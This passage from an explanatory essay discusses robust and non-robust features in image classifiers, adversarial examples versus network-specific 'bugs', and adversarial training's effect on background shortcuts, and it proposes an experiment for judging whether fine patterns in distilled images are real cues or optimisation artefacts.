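where $g$ gives the features in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the new image $x_r$ the label of $x$. Anything left over from the starting photograph was unrelated to this label, so the only useful features in the new set should be those that the robust network uses. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network produced a non-robust set. Its images still looked mostly like the starting photographs, so their labels seemed wrong to people.

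The table shows percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
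| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust set gave a moderately robust network, so fragility depends partly on the training data. The non-robust set is more relevant to diagnosis, because a network trained on its images, which looked mislabelled, classified nearly 88% of real photographs correctly.

Another experiment isolated the invisible cues more strictly. The researchers altered each photograph slightly, within a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then labelled it as that class. With random target classes, a new network trained on these images reached 63.3% on unaltered test photographs. They also tried a fixed rule in which the target was always the class after the true one, so a network that had learned to use the visible object would have done worse than guessing. The new network reached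 43.7%, against 10% for guessing, so it had evidently learned from the tiny alterations. These must resemble something in real photographs that predicts the class.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a model relies on non-robust features, explanations of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. So if a probe relies partly on these features, a distilled image that shows only recognisable things leaves out part of what the probe uses.

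The construction of Ilyas and colleagues also resembles Linear Gradient Matching, since both adjust pixels until the features of a fixed network reach a target. But their datasets were as large as the original training set. Across 50,000 images, traces of the starting photographs average out because they are unrelated to the labels. With one synthetic image per class, any accidental pattern left by the optimisation is perfectly correlated with the label.

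High accuracy also means something different in the two tests. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, including some with other architectures, so the patterns had to be useful beyond the network that produced them. A probe on the backbone used for distillation doesn't test this, because a pattern overfitted to that backbone can train the probe well without occurring in any photograph.

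### Objections and later findings

Not every adversarial example contains a usable cue. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and found that a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of fragility. Gabriel Goh pointed out that faint traces of visible features could leak into the images with random target classes, and showed that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. His objection does not affect the experiment with the fixed rule, because visible features there indicate the wrong class.

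Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments and looked for a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. Their main test uses four more networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. If an altered image also changes these networks' predictions, the attack has probably changed a real cue. If their predictions barely change, the attack has exploited a quirk of the original network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

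Networks trained on ordinary adversarial images reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Networks trained on bugs, the images optimised not to affect the copies, reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. When the images were altered with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network still assigned 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images to the target class, but only 3.9% of the bugs. It classified 85.7% of the bugs correctly again.

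Crawford and colleagues also found evidence that the robust sets still contain non-robust features. Under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained normally on the robust set kept 2.0%. They report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took such a gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. They argue instead that the network trained on the robust set had again learned non-robust features, since most successful attacks on it at this budget also affected its retrained copies. When they used this network to build another set of images, the new images looked mostly like the starting photographs, as in the original non-robust set.

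Even when a training image clearly shows the right object, the network can therefore learn something else from it. This may also be true of the dogs in DINO-v2's distilled images.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often increases shortcut reliance, which it should reduce if shortcuts and fragility had the same cause. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the shape feature is ±4 and the background feature is ±3. A classifier that uses only shape is at a distance of 4 from every image, so an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 4.5 always succeeds. A classifier with weights $(4, 3)$ is at a distance of 5 from the bias-aligned images and withstands the attack on all of them. Adversarial training at this budget favours the second classifier, although bias-conflicting images are now only 1.4 from its boundary. Using the background helps,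 even though it is less reliable, because the attacker then has to spread the budget over both features.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change both features by the full budget at once. The largest change that a bias-aligned image withstands is therefore a weighted average of the two feature sizes, 4 and 3. Using the background, the smaller feature, lowers this average, so adversarial training discourages it. If the background feature were ±6, using it would raise the average. The theoretical results of Moayeri and colleagues for linear regression follow the same pattern.

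They then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with an $\ell_2$ budget and ten with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. On the swapped-background images of Xiao and colleagues, nine of the $\ell_2$ networks and five of the $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than ordinarily trained ones when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. For one ResNet50, $\ell_2$ training raised the relative loss in accuracy from 9.7% to 18.9%.

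The Waterbirds experiment is closer to the setting of distilled sets, because the researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images than ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could exaggerate some comparisons. To allow for this, the researchers divided accuracy on unusual images by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio stayed about the same for noisy and blurred images but fell for household objects photographed in unusual places and positions. This drop is consistent with greater reliance on backgrounds, although the objects' unusual angles may have contributed.

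Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained a linear classifier, used it to alter the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. With $\ell_\infty$ changes and a moderately strong spurious correlation, the second classifier often did better on balanced test data. It could also do better under a very strong correlation if the intended feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was clearer and the correlation very strong, both types of change could reduce accuracy. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but all the data were synthetic, with two features. Shortcuts are most likely when the spurious cue is clear and strongly correlated with the label, and adversarial training seems least helpful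 in those cases.

This is also a reason not to use an adversarially trained backbone to make unreadable distilled images clearer. The images probably would be clearer, since images built from a robust network tend to resemble their labels. But they would show what that backbone relies on, and it may rely on backgrounds more than the backbone in the developer's product does.

### Invisible cues and artefacts in distilled images

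Inspecting synthetic images by eye can reveal only cues that people can see, so the classifier may rely on a faint texture left by a camera or image compression even when the images show clear dogs. When the images show only fine patterns, these may be real cues or artefacts of the optimisation. Cazenavette and colleagues say the patterns in overfitted images look adversarial, and the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that either explanation is possible.

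*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes a test that accepts or rejects a suspected shortcut across a whole dataset, even when people can't see the cue. But somebody still has to suspect the shortcut first. To find out whether a strange pattern in a distilled image deserves suspicion, researchers could adapt the retrained copies of Crawford and colleagues:

1. Train several small backbones on the same photographs with the same settings but different random seeds.
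2. Distil a labelled dataset with one of them. Subtract a blurred version of each synthetic image to isolate its fine detail.
3. Train probes on this fine detail, using each of the other backbones, and test them on real photographs.
4. Add the fine detail faintly to photographs of other classes and count how often the developer's classifier, which uses the distilling backbone, switches to the class of the synthetic image.

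| Source of the fine detail | Probes on the retrained backbones | Developer's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real cue that the classifier uses | Well above guessing | Often switches |
| Real cue that it barely uses | Well above guessing | Rarely switches |
| Artefact of the optimisation | Near guessing | May switch anyway |

The retrained backbones are essential because an artefact can fool any classifier on the distilling backbone. Comparing them is also better for this purpose than comparing, say, CLIP and MoCo-v3, which may encode different real cues. Rotating the synthetic images slightly would take less compute as a first check, since Linear Gradient Matching does not use rotations and artefacts may lose their effect when rotated.

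The experiment would also need a case with a known answer. Researchers could mark every training photograph of one class with a pattern too faint for people to see, then repeat the procedure. If the probes on the retrained backbones failed to detect this planted pattern, near-chance accuracy for an unknown pattern would not show that the unknown pattern was an artefact.
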